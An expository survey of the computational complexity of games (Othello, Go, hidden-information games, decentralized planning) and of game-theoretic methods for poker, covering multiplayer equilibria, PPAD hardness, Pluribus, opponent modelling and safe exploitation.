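A program can search Othello one line of play at a time, keeping only the current line in memory. The game is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It is also PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

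Games of Go can last much longer, because captures empty parts of the board. Lichtenstein and Sipser, in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*, proved that finding the winner from a given position on an n-by-n board is PSPACE-hard. Wolfe, in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, proved the same for endgames in which the board has split into small independent areas. In 1983 J. M. Robson showed that the general problem is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and these provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

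Exponential time is enough for Go under Japanese rules because they forbid only the immediate recapture of a stone, so a program needs to record little more than the board to describe a position. There are at most 3^(n²) boards, and a program can list them all. Under superko, a position must also include the earlier boards. A single game may pass through exponentially many of them, so even recording it could take exponential memory. Demaine and Hearn's survey lists Go under other rules only as PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Superko also makes solving slower in practice. Kharma and Schintke report that one early solver needed 3.3 seconds for the four-by-four board under the simpler rule and 1.1 hours under a form of superko.

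These results describe the hardest positions, which may never come up in good play. In Hex, for example, finding the winner from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete, although the first player can always win from the empty board.

In *Constraint Logic*, Demaine and Hearn reproduced the general pattern with one family of games, in which players reverse arrows in a network. The table gives the complexity class for which each version is complete. "Bounded" means the number of moves is at most polynomial in the size of the network.

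| Length of play | One player | Two players who see everything | Teams with private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | NP | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| Unbounded | PSPACE | EXPTIME | undecidable |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case correctly. The table leaves out two opponents with private information, which is the case closest to poker.

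### Two players with hidden cards

Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) describes a family of games that resembles poker. A referee knows the whole state, makes the chance moves, and tells each player only what that player is allowed to know. The number of moves is polynomial in the length of the input, and the players may randomize. The problem is to decide whether the first player wins at least half the time when both play as well as possible.

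If both players see everything, this problem is PSPACE-complete. It remains PSPACE-complete if coin tosses replace one of the players, so chance alone doesn't make it harder. With private information and perfect recall, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, like Go under Japanese rules. Exponential time is enough because a program can write out the exponentially large game tree and solve its linear program. Even distinguishing games that the first player wins at least two thirds of the time from those that player wins at most one third of the time is just as hard. If the first player has imperfect recall, the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete.

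The theorem covers the whole family, so a particular game in it, such as limit poker with n cards, could be easier.

### One player who cannot see the state

Similar results exist for a single agent planning in a world that changes at random. The input lists every state of the world and the probabilities of moving between them. If the agent can see the state, finding the best plan is in P. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent receives only partial observations and the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.

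The agent can replace the hidden state with a belief state, as in the example with the two doors, but each history of actions and observations may lead to a different belief. Garrido-Merchán counts 4^10, or about a million, histories after ten steps when there are two actions and two possible observations at each step.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that the problem is undecidable if the agent can go on forever. No algorithm can tell, for every such world, whether some plan achieves a given result, and no algorithm can always approximate the best result. The world has finitely many states, but the agent's beliefs can take infinitely many values. Their finding about approximation assumes that late rewards count as much as early ones. If rewards are instead discounted by a fixed factor at each step, a program can approximate the best result as closely as required by ignoring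 everything after some point.

### Certain wins with private positions

Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, studied games in which each player can hide part of the position from the other. Positions are limited in size, but a game can last any number of moves. The problem is to decide whether a player has a deterministic strategy that is certain to win. Reif proved that for the hardest of these games, this problem is complete for doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n).

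Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, explain why this much time is enough. They replace the true position with the set of all positions that the player can't rule out, which is a belief state without probabilities. Nothing in the new game is hidden from that player, so backward induction works again, but the new game can be exponentially larger. Ten hidden yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 positions and therefore 2^1024 sets of positions, a number with 309 digits.

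The problem of deciding whether a player has a strategy that is certain to win leaves out bluffing. Such a strategy must beat every possible reply, including lucky guesses, so the answer would be the same if the opponent could see everything. In matching pennies, neither player has such a strategy, and the theory gives no further information.

### Partners who cannot compare notes

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents who share a goal but receive separate observations. They proved that finding the best joint plan is NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of world states.

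The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which a wall of 1,024 by 1,024 squares must be covered with a few types of tile, following rules about which types may be neighbours. In the game, forty coin tosses choose two squares at random. Each agent sees only one of them and must name a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, put the wrong tile in the top left corner, or break the rules for neighbouring squares. They can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the whole wall, which has more than a million squares. The game lasts 41 steps, and its description grows only slowly with the size of the wall.

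An agent that saw both squares wouldn't need a complete tiling, because it could choose a suitable pair of tiles each time. Similarly, a single planner can choose the best action for each history separately. Partners must choose whole plans together, because the best action for one depends on what the other would do after every history the other might have seen. Garrido-Merchán calculates that the number of ten-step plans for one agent with two actions and two observations has about 105,000 digits. The problem stays NEXPTIME-hard even if the partners' observations together reveal the entire state, because neither partner has all the observations.

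### A finite game that no algorithm can decide

Gary Peterson and John Reif announced in 1979 that games between teams with private information are undecidable when play has no limit, even with three players and a fixed amount of state. Demaine and Hearn found two problems with the argument. In Peterson and Reif's main example, a player could change any number of settings in one turn. This left no way to force the opponent's moves, so the game was decidable. The proof also required that neither partner know how many turns the other had taken, which both would know if everyone moved in order. Demaine and Hearn gave a new proof for games in which players move in order.

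The proof turns any computer program into a game between a checker and two partners who can't communicate. Each partner must recite, one symbol per turn, a record of the program's memory at the start and after each step. The partners win if a record reaches the end of the run without a mistake, and the checker wins by catching a mistake.

The checker's memory is small and fixed, so it can't store a whole snapshot, but it can compare the two recitals as they go along. If both partners are at the same place in the run, their symbols must match. If one is exactly one snapshot ahead, the checker can test whether the later snapshot follows from the earlier one, because each step of the program changes only a few neighbouring symbols.

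Each partner recites two separate copies of the record. On each turn, the checker privately tells each partner which copy to continue, so neither knows what the other was told. The other partner might be at the same place or one snapshot behind, so any false symbol risks discovery. Only correct records are safe, so the partners can force a win exactly when the program eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it finishes, so no algorithm can decide who wins all of these games.

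The game has finitely many positions and must eventually repeat one, but Demaine and Hearn explain that the players don't know when this has happened. To play well, they must remember the whole game so far, so their strategies need unlimited memory even though the position does not.

Every hidden fact in such a game is part of its state. The rules are finite, nothing is random, and an observer who saw everything could follow each move. If the partners can force a win, a program that tries longer and longer strategies will eventually find a winning one, but no method can establish in every case that they can't. Including the hidden facts in the state therefore makes a game precise but doesn't guarantee that anyone can calculate its answer.

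Reif and Peterson proved that the problem is decidable when teammates' knowledge is nested, meaning that they can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. Each additional level of knowledge can still make the running time exponentially longer.

### Why poker is not such a case

A hand of poker must end, because it has a fixed number of betting rounds and the players have limited chips. Reif and Peterson point out that when the number of moves and the options at each move are limited, a program can test every strategy. This makes a hand of bridge decidable too, despite its partnerships, because play stops after 52 cards. For two-player poker, solving the linear program is much faster than testing every strategy, and it also finds the right probabilities.

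A two-player match that continues until one player has all the chips has no fixed number of hands. However, the dealer reshuffles the cards after every hand, and only the stack sizes and whose turn it is to deal carry over. Both players can see these, so uncertainty about the state can't build up without limit the way it does in the undecidable games.

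## Does a third player change the answer?

The most widely played form of no-limit Texas hold'em has six players. The results so far about values, equilibria and safe search cover two-player zero-sum games, and they rely on one player's gain always equaling the other's loss.

A short proof shows how much depends on this. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, and let u be the first player's average result. Then

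u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).

The first step holds because x is a best reply to y. The second holds because y′ is the second player's best reply to x′, so it minimizes the first player's payoff. Swapping the two equilibria gives the same chain in the other direction, so all these payoffs are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value, and the players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees its player at least this value, because the opponent's equilibrium strategy is already the most damaging reply.

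### Three equilibria with three values

Suppose Ann and Ben each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. Carl makes no choice, and only pays or collects.

| Choices | Ann | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Both right | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| One left, one right | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Both players choosing left is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, and so is both choosing right. In a third equilibrium, each chooses left 40 per cent of the time, so the other averages 0.2 whichever side they choose. Ann's result is therefore 2, 1 or 0.2, depending on the equilibrium. If Ann plays left from the first equilibrium and Ben plays right from the second, both lose 1. Ann can guarantee herself an average of 0.2 by choosing left 40 per cent of the time, but that equilibrium is the worst of the three for both players.

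Carl is there only to make the payoffs sum to zero. Without him, Ann and Ben play a two-player game with the same equilibria, but it isn't zero-sum. Schmid notes that adding players is essentially the same as dropping the zero-sum condition.

Equilibrium selection is the problem of choosing among several equilibria. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate it with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players pick points on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. With three players on a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form an equilibrium, and so do 1, 5 and 9, or 2, 6 and 10. If one player takes 12 from the first set, another takes 5 from the second, and the last takes 10 from the third, the player at 12 is two hours from the nearest rival and would do better at half past one. The three choices are therefore not an equilibrium, even though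 each player correctly solved the game.

### The same trouble when nothing is hidden

Hidden information may be the cause, since Ann and Ben can't see each other's choices. A game with open moves can test this. Ann either stops, which gives everyone zero, or goes on. If she goes on, Carl sees this and decides whether Ben pays Ann 2 or Ann pays Ben 2. Carl gets zero either way.

Backward induction starts with Carl's decision, where his options are equally good for him. If he would favour Ann, she should go on and win 2, but if he would favour Ben, she should stop and get zero. Both outcomes are equilibria, and Ann cannot calculate which player Carl would favour. Ties don't cause this problem in Go, because two moves that are equally good for one player are equally good for the other.

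Removing the tie makes the answer unique but doesn't protect Ann. Suppose Carl earns 1 for favouring Ann, at Ben's expense, and nothing for favouring Ben. By backward induction, Ann should now go on and win 2. But if Carl favours Ben, by mistake or out of a grudge, he gives up 1 and Ann loses 2 instead. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where anything a player gives up by mistake goes to the opponent.

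Having more than two players is therefore enough to remove the single answer, even when nothing is hidden. Schmid reaches a similar conclusion about multiplayer games of perfect information, and sees no consensus on what should replace the two-player solution. Hidden information adds the difficulty of finding an equilibrium quickly. Backward induction finds one in a single pass through the game tree when moves are open, however many players there are, but no known method is comparably fast when moves are hidden and there are more than two players.

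### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou explain in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that NP-completeness is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find an equilibrium, since NP-complete problems seem hard largely because a solution may not exist. The paper instead uses PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution.

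The standard PPAD problem involves a network of points joined by arrows. It may have 2^100 points, too many to list, but a short program gives the arrows at any point. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and the starting point has only an arrow out. The path from the start can't loop back, because a loop would need a second arrow into some point or an arrow into the start. The path must therefore end somewhere, and the problem is to find any endpoint other than the start. Following the arrows could take about 10^30 steps, and nobody knows a fast general shortcut. PPAD consists of all the problems that a computer can quickly convert into this one, and the PPAD-complete problems are the hardest of them.

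Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of a three-player game is PPAD-complete. Nash's proof relied on Brouwer's theorem, which says that any continuous function from a cube to itself leaves some point where it is. Their proof works in the opposite direction and builds a game from such a function. Three players each choose between two options, and their three probabilities mark a point in the cube. Other players act as arithmetic gates that compute the function, and the payoffs push the first three towards its output. The game is in equilibrium only where the function leaves the point in place. The proof then reduces this large game to one with three players.

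Within months, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding an equilibrium in two-player games is PPAD-complete too if the payoffs need not sum to zero, though many researchers had expected it to be easier. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, add that even very accurate approximations are hard to find. Brown and Sandholm point out that three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because adding a player like Carl, who has no choices and absorbs the difference, makes any two-player game zero-sum.

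In some three-player games, every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, so a computer usually looks for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. According to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026), finding an exact equilibrium in a three-player game is complete for another class, FIXP.

Rough approximations can be hard as well. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, fast algorithms find strategies where nobody can gain more than about 0.31 by switching in two-player games, or 0.5 in three-player games. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the arrow problem takes roughly exponential time, then for any limit below 1, even 0.99, there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can always meet that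 limit. Recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude present faster algorithms for a related problem about logical formulas, but Deng and colleagues explain that these results don't directly contradict the assumption about the arrow problem.

Economists also study correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. A mediator who tosses a coin and tells Ann and Ben either "both left" or "both right" gives each of them 1.5 on average. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) notes that a polynomial-time algorithm finds such an equilibrium when the payoffs are listed in full, but proves the problem PPAD-complete for a broader class of games. Poker has no mediator, and a game can have many correlated equilibria, so the problem of choosing among equilibria remains.

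### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm designed Pluribus to consistently beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. They did not aim for an equilibrium, because finding one is hard and playing one might be unwise if the other players follow different equilibria.

Pluribus first computed a blueprint by playing against copies of itself, using a form of CFR that samples hands. Outside two-player zero-sum games, CFR has no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. The calculation took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and renting the server would have cost about $144. The Libratus project had used about 25 million core hours.

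During play, Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first betting round and usually searches after that. Solving to the end of the hand would take too long with so many players, so the search stops early. Each remaining player then chooses among four ways to continue: the blueprint, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. This discourages one-sided strategies, because opponents in the search can switch to a continuation that punishes them. The search lacks the safety guarantee of the two-player methods. Each search starts from the beginning of the current betting round, in case opponents have already changed their strategies during that round.

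Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two experiments. In one, five professionals from a pool of 13 played against one copy of the program over 12 days. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method that removes much of the luck from the results.

| Experiment | Hands | Pluribus's margin, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Standard error |
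|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 |
| One professional, five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 |

Both margins are statistically significant on a one-sided test, but their sizes are uncertain. The first is 1.9 standard errors above zero, so the true margin could be close to zero or twice as large as measured. Ferguson's individual loss was small enough to be luck. Facebook put the first margin at about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, if each chip were worth a dollar.

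*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) questions what these matches measure, because most players fold in the first round and a large share of hold'em hands quickly become contests between two people. Those two then divide a fixed pot, as in the two-player game. The paper instead studies Liar's Poker, a game popular in financial markets, because everyone stays involved throughout.

### Recent work on multiplayer poker

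Three-player Kuhn poker uses four cards and has 48 information sets, four times as many as the two-player version. With two players, the average result is linear in one player's sequence weights once the other's are fixed. With three, each player's result depends on the product of the other two players' unknown weights, so a linear program no longer works. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) wrote the problem as quadratic equations and solved it quickly after removing some clearly bad actions, but the full game remained unsolved after 24 hours. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) limited the size of some unknowns and found an equilibrium in 0.6 to 16.3 seconds, depending on the limits. The game has infinitely many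 equilibria, and the program returns one of them.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, explain why safe search from two-player poker doesn't carry over to games with more players. Their example is a small zero-sum game, restated here with Ann, Ben and Carl, in which Carl again has no choice.

| Ann | Ben | Ann's result | Ben's result | Carl's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
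| holds back | stays or defends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attacks | stays | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| attacks | defends | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Ann holding back and Ben staying is an equilibrium. But if Ann attacks while Ben stays, one unit passes from Ben to Carl and Ann's payoff doesn't change. A program playing for Ann could therefore recalculate, find attacking just as good, and choose it, which would give Ben a reason to switch. In a two-player zero-sum game, a change that leaves one player's payoff the same can't hurt the other.

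Li and Huang prove a limit on how much recalculation can increase any single player's gain from switching strategy. The program can compute this limit after each search and keep its blueprint if the limit is too high. Without this check, recalculation did more than negligible harm in 80 per cent of updates in three-player Kuhn poker and 12 per cent in three-player Leduc poker. The check rejected all the harmful updates. It also rejected more than half of the updates from a standard search method in Kuhn poker, and 14 per cent in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took 27 seconds after a 170-minute search.

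### Collusion and teams

An equilibrium does not protect players against collusion, because it rules out only gains that one player can make alone. Li and Huang's check has the same limitation. In the same small game, if Ann and Carl have agreed to share their winnings, Ann will attack, and they will each gain half a unit from Ben. The rules of poker forbid collusion, and Brown and Sandholm asked their professionals not to collude.

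If everyone knows who is on which side, however, a contest between two teams can have a single value again. Suppose Ann and Ben are partners against Carl. Ann and Ben each show heads or tails while Carl calls a side, and the partners win if they show the same side and Carl calls the other. If Ann and Ben randomize separately, the most they can guarantee is a 25 per cent chance of winning, by each showing heads half the time. But whatever probabilities Carl uses, partners who know them can win at least 50 per cent of the time by both showing the side he calls less often. The two sides of von Neumann's minimax equation are therefore 25 and 50 per cent, so the theorem fails. If Ann and Ben secretly toss one coin beforehand and both follow it, they can guarantee 50 per cent, and both sides of the equation are 50 per cent.

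Recent work that Sokota and colleagues cite uses this kind of coordination to turn any zero-sum game between two teams into a two-player zero-sum game. Each team gets an imaginary coordinator who knows only what every member of the team knows. Before a member acts, the coordinator announces a plan to the team that gives an action for every private hand the member might hold. The member then takes the action listed for their actual hand. Partners who can't talk during the game can achieve the same effect by agreeing beforehand on the coordinator's rules and a list of random numbers.

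The difficulty is the number of possible plans. A partner with three possible cards and two actions has 2^3 = 8 plans at each decision. A partner with any of the 1,326 starting hands in hold'em and three actions has 3^1326, a number with 633 digits. Separate action probabilities for each hand would be much shorter to write down, but they can't always capture the coordination between partners. Programs can still play such games well without solving them. For example, the training and search methods behind Ataraxos, the Stratego program, also produced a program that beat the previous best at dou dizhu, in which two of the three players are partners. If play can continue indefinitely, Demaine and Hearn's result means that some team games can't be solved by any algorithm.

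Six-player poker would also have a definite value for one player if the other five coordinated in this way as a team. Averaged over the six seats, that value is at most zero, because otherwise all six players could use the same strategy and all win. It is at least −250 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because a player who always folds loses only the two forced bets, 1.5 big blinds in every six hands. A strategy that secured this value would be safe against any conspiracy, but it might win much less than other strategies against five people playing for themselves.

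## What if the opponent's strategy is the unknown?

The safe strategy and the most profitable one can also differ when only two people play. An equilibrium strategy for two-player poker guarantees at least the value of the game on average, and computing it requires no information about the opponent. Winning as much as possible from a particular opponent requires at least an estimate of how that opponent plays, which the rules of poker don't provide.

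### A loose caller in Kuhn poker

In the equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the second player calls a bet with the queen a third of the time. Suppose an opponent always calls with the queen but otherwise plays the equilibrium. None of the first player's equilibrium strategies gains from this habit, and they all still lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

A first player who knows about the habit can do better. Bluffing with the jack now always loses two chips, so the first player stops doing it and loses one chip with the jack. The queen still averages −1/3. Betting the king wins one chip from the jack and two from the queen, or 3/2 on average. The result is

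(−1 − 1/3 + 3/2) / 3 = 1/18.

A first player who knows the habit can win 1/18 per hand instead of losing 1/18. But if the opponent notices the missing bluffs and starts folding the queen to every bet, the first player loses 1/9 per hand, 1/18 more than in equilibrium. Bluffing half as often as in equilibrium, instead of never, halves both the gain and the possible extra loss.

The table adds an opponent who calls a bet with any card, even the jack, which cannot win. It gives the first player's average result per hand, in eighteenths of a chip.

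| First player's strategy | Against equilibrium play | Against a player who always calls with the queen | Against a player who calls with any card | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium that never bets first | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Equilibrium that always bets the king | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Bets the king, never bluffs | −1 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Bets the king and the queen, never bluffs | −2 | 0 | 6 | −3 |

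The two equilibrium strategies have the same guarantee, but only one profits from an opponent who calls with the jack. No row is best in every column, so the rules alone don't determine which strategy to use.

### The opponent's habits as a hidden card

Harsanyi's method for handling unknown types suggests a way to include the opponent in the calculation. Chance draws the opponent's whole strategy from a known population before the first hand, and the first player never sees the draw.

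Suppose half of all opponents are loose callers, who always call with the queen, and the other half play the equilibrium. When the first player bets the king, the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the queen, so a loose caller calls half the time and an equilibrium player one sixth of the time. By Bayes' rule, one call raises the probability of facing a loose caller from 1/2 to 3/4, and one fold lowers it to 3/8. Against a loose caller, that probability takes about 50 hands on average to reach 99 per cent, counting only the evidence from bets with the king. The first player loses nothing while learning this, because never bluffing does as well as bluffing against the equilibrium player.

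The opponent's habits may also vary continuously. A common prior here, the Dirichlet distribution, works as if the player had already watched a few imaginary hands. Suppose a player starts with five imaginary bets against the queen, called a third of the time, and then sees nine calls in ten real bets. The new estimate of the calling rate is (5/3 + 9)/15, or about 71 per cent. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) presents the first exact algorithm for exploiting an opponent under this prior in games with hidden information. It leaves to later work the case in which the opponent's cards are only sometimes revealed, as in real poker, where players who fold don't show their hands.

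Putting the unknown into the state therefore works when the population is fixed. The calculation resembles the gambler's problem with two slot machines, because the opponent's habits are fixed. But somebody has to supply the population, and a wrong one can lead to large losses.

### Poker programs that model their opponents

Billings's *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (2006) called opponent modelling an indispensable part of high-level poker and described programs that the University of Alberta had developed since the 1990s. Poki kept a weight for each hand an opponent might hold and revised the weights after every action. It also used statistics and neural networks to predict what the opponent would do next. A later program, Vexbot, searched the game tree using its estimates of the opponent's behaviour.

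In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured how much a player gains from a good model of the opponent in heads-up limit hold'em, and what happens when the model is wrong. They typically watched a program play 5 million hands, counted how often it took each action in each group of similar situations, and computed a best response to those frequencies. The best response to A60, a weak program from an earlier failed experiment, beat it by 2.17 big blinds per hand. The same strategy lost to all seven other programs tested.

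A restricted Nash response is a compromise between an equilibrium strategy and a best response to a model of the opponent. It comes from solving a modified game in which, with probability p, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand, and otherwise plays freely. The player doesn't know which applies. If p is 0, the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model.

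Kuhn poker shows how p controls the caution. Suppose the model always calls with the queen. While p is below 1/3, the free opponent can fold the queen often enough to bring the overall calling rate back to a third, so the solution is still an equilibrium strategy. Above 1/3, the forced calls alone exceed the equilibrium rate, and the first player should never bluff. The change is sudden in Kuhn poker, but in hold'em, which has many more decisions, Johanson and colleagues could adjust the balance gradually. They also proved that no strategy can earn more against the model than a restricted response does without being more exploitable.

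The table compares three strategies in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The average covers all eight programs, including A60.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 93 | 56 | 0 |

The restricted response gave up almost three quarters of the winnings from A60 but lost far less against opponents it wasn't built to beat. In another test, Johanson and colleagues let a program choose among four such responses according to how well each was doing. In 1,000-hand matches it beat two programs by more than the near-equilibrium strategy did, although none of the four responses had been built to beat either program. A version that chose among four pure best responses did badly against both.

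Using a single value of p assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable, although a program may have seen some situations thousands of times and others never. Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, therefore let the probability differ between information sets, so that the response relies most on the model where there are the most observations. A further problem in very large games is that the search stops before the end of the hand. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, point out that existing methods assumed rational play after that point and so could adapt to only a small part of an opponent's behaviour.

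In the solver GTO Wizard, the user supplies the model of the opponent. The user sets how often the opponent takes an action at one decision, and the program finds the least exploitable way for the opponent to play at that frequency. Pitt reports that users can also practise against eight ready-made profiles, such as "calling stations", who call too much, and "nits", who play too few hands. The software computes the response, but the user must decide which profile fits a real opponent.

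### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can lose more than an equilibrium strategy. In 2011 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, report that the pair disproved this in 2015. The pair's solution relies on what they call gifts, which an opponent gives by playing a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player's.

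Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker uses the equilibrium that always bets the king, and the opponent's strategy is to call that bet with the jack. This call loses the opponent an extra chip whenever the first player has the king and the opponent has the jack, which is one deal in six. The first player can therefore add 1/6 of a chip to a running total of extra expected winnings. Never bluffing risks at most 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the total covers three hands without bluffing. After each hand, the player updates the total by assuming that the opponent used the most damaging strategy consistent with the revealed cards and actions. The total can't fall below zero, so the player still averages at least the value of the game over the whole match.

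The opponent who always calls with the queen never gives such a gift, because that call is a best response to every equilibrium strategy the first player has. As long as the first player keeps to equilibrium play, the account stays at zero and the first player loses 1/18 per hand, although another strategy would win 1/18. To win that money, the first player has to accept some risk before receiving anything.

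Jeary and Turrini tested a version of this rule in six-card Kuhn poker, playing 1,000 hands at a time as the first player, for whom the game is worth −0.061 chips per hand.

| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy | With safe exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.141 | 0.270 |
| Plays at random for 100 hands, then plays a best response | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| Plays close to equilibrium | −0.061 | −0.061 |

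The rule nearly doubled the winnings against a random player and did no harm against the opponent who turned hostile. It could gain almost nothing against an opponent close to equilibrium, because such an opponent can be exploited very little.

Another approach is to limit the risk in advance. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that builds a cautious model of the opponent, computes several restricted responses and measures exactly how exploitable each one is. It plays a response only if its exploitability is within a fixed budget, so a wrong model can reduce the winnings but can't raise the expected loss above the budget. In Leduc hold'em, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the program was winning an average of 0.21 chips per hand more than equilibrium play by the end of 800 hands against 24 flawed opponents. A player who knew each opponent's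 strategy exactly would have gained 1.17.

Li and Huang also tested an opponent that deliberately played badly at first, then switched to a best response once the program had adapted. Without a budget, the program lost 1.25 chips per hand on average, and with one it lost 0.009. Slow learning accounted for most of the gain the program failed to collect. If an opponent takes some action 28 per cent of the time instead of the equilibrium 10 per cent, confirming the difference takes around 1,000 observations, but 800 hands supply only tens of observations for each type of situation. Against 12 opponents with small errors spread over many decisions, the program found something to exploit in one of them after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

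*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) limits the total loss instead of the loss per hand. It proves that a learner can keep its total expected loss, relative to a chosen safe strategy, below a constant however long the match lasts, while its winnings from an exploitable opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the learner sees only the results of its own choices, the safe strategy must use every action at least occasionally. A first player who accepts a limited loss of this kind can test whether the opponent calls too often with the queen.

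### When the opponent is also learning

The methods above either assume that the opponent's habits are fixed or limit the damage if they are not. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, under certain conditions, two players who both learn by Bayes' rule while repeating the same game forever will come to predict each other accurately, and their play will approach an equilibrium of the repeated game. Each player must see every past action, know their own payoffs, start with beliefs about the other's strategy, and always do what those beliefs make most profitable, counting later rounds somewhat less than earlier ones. Each player's beliefs must also give positive probability to the strategy that the other really uses, a condition economists call a grain of truth.

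Repeated matching pennies shows how much the condition helps. Suppose the guesser has a list of fixed rules the hider might follow, such as "always heads" or "switch after every loss", with a prior probability for each. The guesser always calls the side that the remaining rules make more likely, so each wrong call eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. If the true rule started with a probability of 1/1,000, the guesser can make at most nine wrong calls, however long the game lasts. Ten would leave all the remaining rules, including the true one, with a total prior probability of at most 1/1,024.

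Now suppose the hider knows the guesser's list and probabilities. The hider can work out each call in advance and choose the other side, so the guesser is wrong in every round. The guesser can't have given this rule any positive probability, because the guesser would then have stopped making mistakes. A longer list doesn't help, since the hider can do the same with any list. The hider's rule is also hardly more complicated than the guesser's.

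In 1997 John Nachbar showed that this is a problem for both players at once. Suppose their lists are equally broad, so that whenever the hider's list includes a rule for calling, the guesser's list includes the rule for hiding that always defeats it. If the hider's list included the rule the guesser actually uses, the guesser's list would include a rule that defeats the guesser every time. That is impossible if the guesser learns to predict every rule on their list and plays the best response, so the hider's list must leave out the guesser's actual rule. Nachbar proved for many repeated games that if the players' beliefs are broad in this way and each learns to predict everything they consider possible, their own best strategies fall outside what the other considers possible. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is correct, but players who both predict and optimize can't in general meet its condition.

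Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar result in 2001 for players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. They started from games such as matching pennies and changed each payoff by a small random amount known only to the player who receives it. The argument is simplest if the players care only about the current round. An optimizing player then picks one side for certain unless their prediction makes both sides exactly equally good, which has probability zero with random payoffs. If both players predicted accurately, each would therefore be nearly certain of the other's choice. But they can't both be right, because a guesser who expects heads calls heads, and a hider who expects that call chooses tails. At least one player is badly wrong in every round, whatever method they use to learn.

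Garrido-Merchán also points out that a learning program can correctly treat the other players as part of its environment while their strategies are fixed, but not when everyone is learning at the same time.

One reply to these results is that a player doesn't have to predict the opponent. A guesser who tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds against any hider, including one who knows the method. CFR also approaches an equilibrium of poker without either side forming beliefs about the other's strategy. The impossibility results therefore don't change what equilibrium play guarantees, but they do limit how reliably a player can win more than that.

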